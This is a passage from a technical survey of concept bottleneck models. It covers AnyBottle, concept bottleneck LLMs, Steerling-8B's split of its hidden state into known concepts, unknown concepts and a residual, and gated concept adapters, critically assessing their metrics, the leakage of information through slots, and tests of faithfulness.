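where cⱼ holds feature j's values across all inputs and R here is the part of the teacher's outputs that the current concepts fail to predict. A feature scores highly if it rises and falls with that unexplained part. The process ends when no useful candidate remains, when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when several rounds bring no improvement, or at a fixed limit.

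Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used an average of 145 concepts and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its teachers. On five of the six, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full pool of features. Skin lesions were much harder, and the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy. The final head also works with any initial part of the concept list, so the model can stop early on easy images. In one example, it recognised a gorilla with over 90% confidence from two concepts.

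Both methods show that the slots contain enough information to nearly match another model, but neither establishes completeness in the strict sense, which concerns the true concept labels. Random slots would rarely achieve that match with lists this short, but the names still need checking. AnyBottle names its features only after selecting them, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person review the automatic names. AnyBottle also can't add a concept that is missing from its pool.

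Stammer and colleagues acknowledge a further risk of matching a teacher. AnyBottle selects concepts that reduce disagreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concept model will copy it. For example, if a teacher recognises crows by the snow behind them, a feature for snow will explain the teacher's outputs well and may be selected. A reviewer can remove the feature if it is named "snow", but will probably miss it if it is named "black bird".

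## Do concept bottlenecks in language models carry their predictions?

Text classifiers can make their predictions from named concepts alone. Models that generate text also use units without concept names, and the main published measure for the largest such model doesn't separate the effect of these units from that of the named concepts.

Generation is harder because the model has to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A list of concepts can describe what a passage is about, but it does little to narrow down the next token. Someone who knows that a text is sports news in a neutral tone still can't tell whether the next word is "the", "scored" or a player's name. If the head saw only four yes-or-no slots for the topic of a news story, with exactly one switched on, it could produce only four different sets of next-token probabilities, and it would use the same set at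 every position in a sports story. Completeness therefore fails at almost every token, and a model needs information beyond the concepts to write fluent text.

### Classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built a classifier and a text generator. They trained the classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
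2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, scores how well each concept fits each training text.
3. A correction step sets a concept's score to zero if the score is negative or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a different class from the text's own.
4. A pretrained language model learns slots that match the corrected scores.
5. A sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the slots, with negative slot values set to zero.

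There is no side channel, so the slots carry the whole prediction. The table gives the accuracies.

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Sun and colleagues credit the gain to more accurate concept scores, but the correction also adds information about the answer to the scores. If ChatGPT listed "amazing flavours" for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the food but complains about the price would get a target of zero for that concept, although the concept is present. A slot that matched these targets perfectly would be above zero only for positive reviews, so any value above zero would reveal the class. The detector labels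 in *VLG-CBM* had the same flaw. The trained slots don't follow their targets this closely, though. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, "amazing flavours" is active in a review that the model classified as negative.

To assess faithfulness, the researchers asked three crowdworkers each question. In one task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matched the texts that gave its slot the highest values. The average rating was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a baseline that combined two earlier methods and had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. In the other task, workers compared two models' explanations of the same text and preferred the new model's in half of the comparisons.

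Neither rating is strong evidence of faithfulness. A slot can fit its name on the texts where its value is highest and still carry other information at lower values. Workers who compare explanations can judge which reasons sound better, but they can't see what the model computed.

Switching off the "overpriced" slot changed the prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 Yelp reviews. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as implying overpricing. For the other 21%, either that model misclassified the review or the slot had responded to something else.

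### Generating text

The generator has an unsupervised layer of unnamed units, a side channel, alongside its concept slots. A linear head uses both to score every token in the vocabulary. In the experiments, the concepts were the classes of each dataset, such as the four AG News topics, so almost all the information about wording and grammar had to come from the unnamed units.

The head might then not use the slots at all. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uniform. If this works, the classifier can no longer recover the concepts from the unnamed units, and the head has to get them from the slots.

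They tested this by setting one slot to 100 and the others to 0, generating text without a prompt, and classifying the text with a separate classifier. The classifier assigned the text to the chosen class in 76% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without the adversarial training. The text was less fluent than an ordinary fine-tuned model's on three of the four datasets, as measured by perplexity (how improbable the text is under another language model). On Yelp, perplexity was about twice as high (13.0 against 6.6).

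A linear classifier can miss concept information that the head can still use. Suppose two unnamed units each hold 0 or 1, and the text is about sport exactly when they differ. A linear classifier can't detect this XOR pattern, so the training has nothing to remove. But the head scores thousands of tokens, and its linear scores can favour a different group of tokens for each of the four combinations. It could therefore favour sports words whenever the units differ, without using the sport slot. The steering test shows that the head responds when a slot is set to an extreme value, but it doesn't show how much the slot contributes to predictions on ordinary text.

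### How Steerling-8B splits its hidden state

Steerling-8B, which its developer Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has 33,732 named concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. At each position, the network computes a vector h, the hidden state, which an ordinary model would turn directly into a score for every token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

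h = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ.

Here kᵢ is the slot for known concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a vector that the model learns for that concept. The unknown part û has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no names or labels during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. Each token y has its own vector W_y, and its score is

score of y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

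For example, the token "goal" might get 2.0 from "football", −0.5 from "court cases", 1.2 from the unknown concepts and 0.3 from the residual. These add up to its score of exactly 3.0, so a user can see how much each part contributed. In the later stages of training, the model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position, which keeps the list short. The vector Kᵢ is the same for every text, unlike the vectors in a concept embedding model, so any extra information has to be in the slots' numbers, including which slots are active.

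The sum is exact because of how Guide Labs defines the residual. Since ε = h − k̂ − û, the three parts add up to h whatever the slots contain. If someone shuffled the concept names, the sum would be unchanged. If someone replaced the concept vectors with random ones, the residual would absorb the difference and the sum would still be exact. Exactness is therefore no evidence that the names are right. (For the same reason, a user who edits a slot has to keep the residual at its old value, or the residual will cancel the edit.)

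*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes a similar distinction in its definition of inherent interpretability, which has five conditions. Three concern cause and effect:

- **Nativeness.** The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement.** The stated contributions predict what happens when someone changes a concept, within a set tolerance.
- **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for such changes.

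The other two concern meaning:

- **Interpretation.** Each description accurately covers what its concept variable encodes.
- **Coverage.** The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction.

The paper gives the example of a "sports" slot that also holds information about gender. The slot's stated contribution to the score would be correct, but its description would be incomplete.

### Where the concepts and labels come from

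Guide Labs built its concept list with an automated system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million chunks of text, typically about 150 tokens long, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas grouped these into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the resulting concepts describe subject matter, and about 80 describe tone. A smaller model then labelled the 11 billion chunks of the training text.

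The labels are positive-only, so a missing label doesn't establish that the concept is absent. A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, but not at which token. The labels are also imprecise. When a language model judged 4.93 million of them on new chunks, the average score was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present".

### What the losses reward

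The training objective adds up four losses:

- **Language modelling loss.** This is the answer loss, averaged over the hidden tokens.
- **Concept loss.** The model first combines a slot's values at the chunk's hidden tokens into one probability, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, that the concept occurs at least once. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the chunk's label. Values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.
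- **Reconstruction loss.** This is the squared distance between the unknown part û and what remains of h after subtracting the known part, computed from the true labels.
- **Independence loss.** This penalises covariance between the known part and the unknown part.

The concept loss constrains a slot only loosely. Once the "sports" slot is close to 1 at one hidden token of a labelled chunk, the combined probability is close to 1 regardless of the slot's values at the other hidden tokens. Those values could mark names or verbs without raising the concept loss. In unlabelled chunks, the loss treats the concept as absent, so it penalises a slot for detecting a concept that the labelling model missed.

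The reconstruction and independence losses can't remove extra information from the known slots, because both adjust only the unknown part. Covariance also misses non-linear overlap, such as the XOR pattern above.

The main protection against leakage is teacher forcing, in which training randomly replaces the model's concept predictions with the true labels before computing the token scores. Guide Labs replaced the predictions every time at the start of pretraining and half of the time by the end. In mid-training, a shorter second stage on 150 billion tokens, the replacement rate fell to zero. Training began much like independent training and ended like joint training, in which the answer loss can cause the model to encode extra information in the slots.

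Training also drops the residual at random, so the model learns to rely less on it. When Guide Labs removed the residual altogether from a smaller test model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

### What the metrics show

Guide Labs reports four interpretability metrics, measured after pretraining, after mid-training and after instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests.

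| Metric | Better | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The reported concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the slots detect their concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the test of the labelling model, a chunk had about eight labels. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a concept loss of about 0.0022. An AUC for each concept would be more informative.

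Concept contribution measures how much of a token's score comes from concepts instead of the residual:

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is that part's total contribution to the score. After instruction tuning, concepts of both kinds account for 89.3% of the total and the residual for 10.7%. The metric doesn't show how the 89.3% divides between named and unnamed concepts. Because training pushes the unknown part to reproduce everything that the concept labels leave out, the metric could be close to 1 even if the named concepts contributed nothing.

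One of Guide Labs' own tests suggests that the unknown concepts matter a good deal. In a smaller model, compressing only their vectors lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80. The same formula with only the known term in the numerator would give the named concepts' share.

The independence loss has no natural scale, since doubling the size of both parts would multiply it by 16. Comparisons between the stages are also only approximate, but the loss rose after instruction tuning, which suggests more overlap between known and unknown concepts.

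Alignment is a test of the concept vectors. A language model rates how well each sampled concept's name and description match the tokens whose scores the concept's vector raises most. For "academic publishing", tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN" would be a good match. In a smaller model, alignment depended strongly on teacher forcing. The rating stayed near 2.6 when teacher forcing was reduced to zero during pretraining, compared with about 3.7 when it still replaced half of the predictions. But Steerling-8B's rating did not fall when mid-training removed teacher forcing.

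### How the metrics change with scale

In the smaller models that Guide Labs trained, all four metrics improved with more computation. Larger models mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while more training text mainly improved alignment. Guide Labs fitted curves to these results and extended them to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in the fits. The curves predicted a contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87, slightly better than the 0.876 and 3.77 measured after mid-training. The measured independence loss was 1.55, better than the predicted 2.16.

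During Steerling-8B's pretraining, the combined contribution of the named and unknown concepts rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while the residual's share shrank. The unknown concepts could account for the whole increase, so the named concepts may not have gained anything.

### What the bottleneck costs

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. With the same concept list, its share would fall below 1% in the largest models, because the rest of the network grows faster.

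After mid-training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Guide Labs compares it with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%, and Guide Labs puts Steerling-8B within about 10% of that mean. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

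These comparisons can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in computation, data and architecture. The scaling experiments are better controlled because they compare the same networks with and without the concept module. Guide Labs concludes from them that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as the models grow. The smallest models make this reduction hard to measure, because the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter network. According to the paper, this puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage and makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

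### Does a slot mean what its name says?

How well the slots predict their labels would be the most direct evidence of what they mean, but the concept loss is too insensitive to show this. Guide Labs also ran a human study, which tested the names and labels rather than the slots. Annotators saw only words that were unusually common in the chunks with a given label. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison for 34 concepts, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, human-written names averaged 3.50, and names of nearby concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08. The study therefore supports the concept names, but a slot in the trained model could still represent something else.

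Steering tests whether a concept's vector has the intended effect on the text. Guide Labs adds a multiple of the vector to the hidden states in the later layers, and a language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. The table gives averages over 72 random concepts.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 |
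| Concept named in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, though it damaged the text more. This was true even before the short mid-training phases that trained the model to respond to steering. The result is good evidence that many of the vectors push the output towards the named concept. But a "sports" slot that also rises for male names would still pass, because neither steering nor alignment tests what makes the slot rise in ordinary text.

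A minimality test would fill this gap. A researcher could take chunks with identical concept labels and train a helper to predict something else, such as the gender of the person described, from the known slots. If the helper did better than chance, the slots would hold information that the labels don't account for. Rounding the known slots to 0 or 1, while keeping the unknown part and the residual at their original values, would show whether the model uses the slots' finer differences. Some loss of accuracy after rounding could still come from legitimate uncertainty about a concept.

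Rounded slots could also leak. There are about 2³⁶⁴ ways to choose 32 active concepts from 33,732, so the choice could carry up to 364 bits, and 17 bits are enough to identify any of the model's 100,281 tokens. The slots may carry less than this limit, but a short list of active concepts doesn't ensure that they hold only those concepts.

### Predicting words without a side channel

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) tested a stricter bottleneck. Small modules read the hidden states at several layers of a pretrained language model and turn them into concept values. Learned gates filter these values, and the model pools them over the text. The head receives only the pooled values, so no unnamed channel bypasses them. But the concepts have no labels during training, so training doesn't tie them to particular meanings. Language models name them afterwards from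 the phrases that activate them most.

One experiment hid a single verb or auxiliary in an English sentence and had a concept bottleneck model predict the missing word from the full vocabulary of Qwen, a family of language models. A matched model without the bottleneck ranked the correct word higher. This task is much easier than open-ended generation because the model is given the rest of the sentence and fills only one gap. The bottleneck model's worse result even on this easier task is consistent with the expectation that a limited set of concepts can't easily determine an exact word.

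To test whether the head relied on the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues removed those that most supported the correct word and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. Targeted removal did much more damage. They treat this as evidence that the head uses the concepts, but not as proof that each one has a clean meaning. Even the evidence of use is limited, because removing the largest contributions should do more damage than removing random ones in almost any model, including one whose concept slots hold random mixtures of activations.
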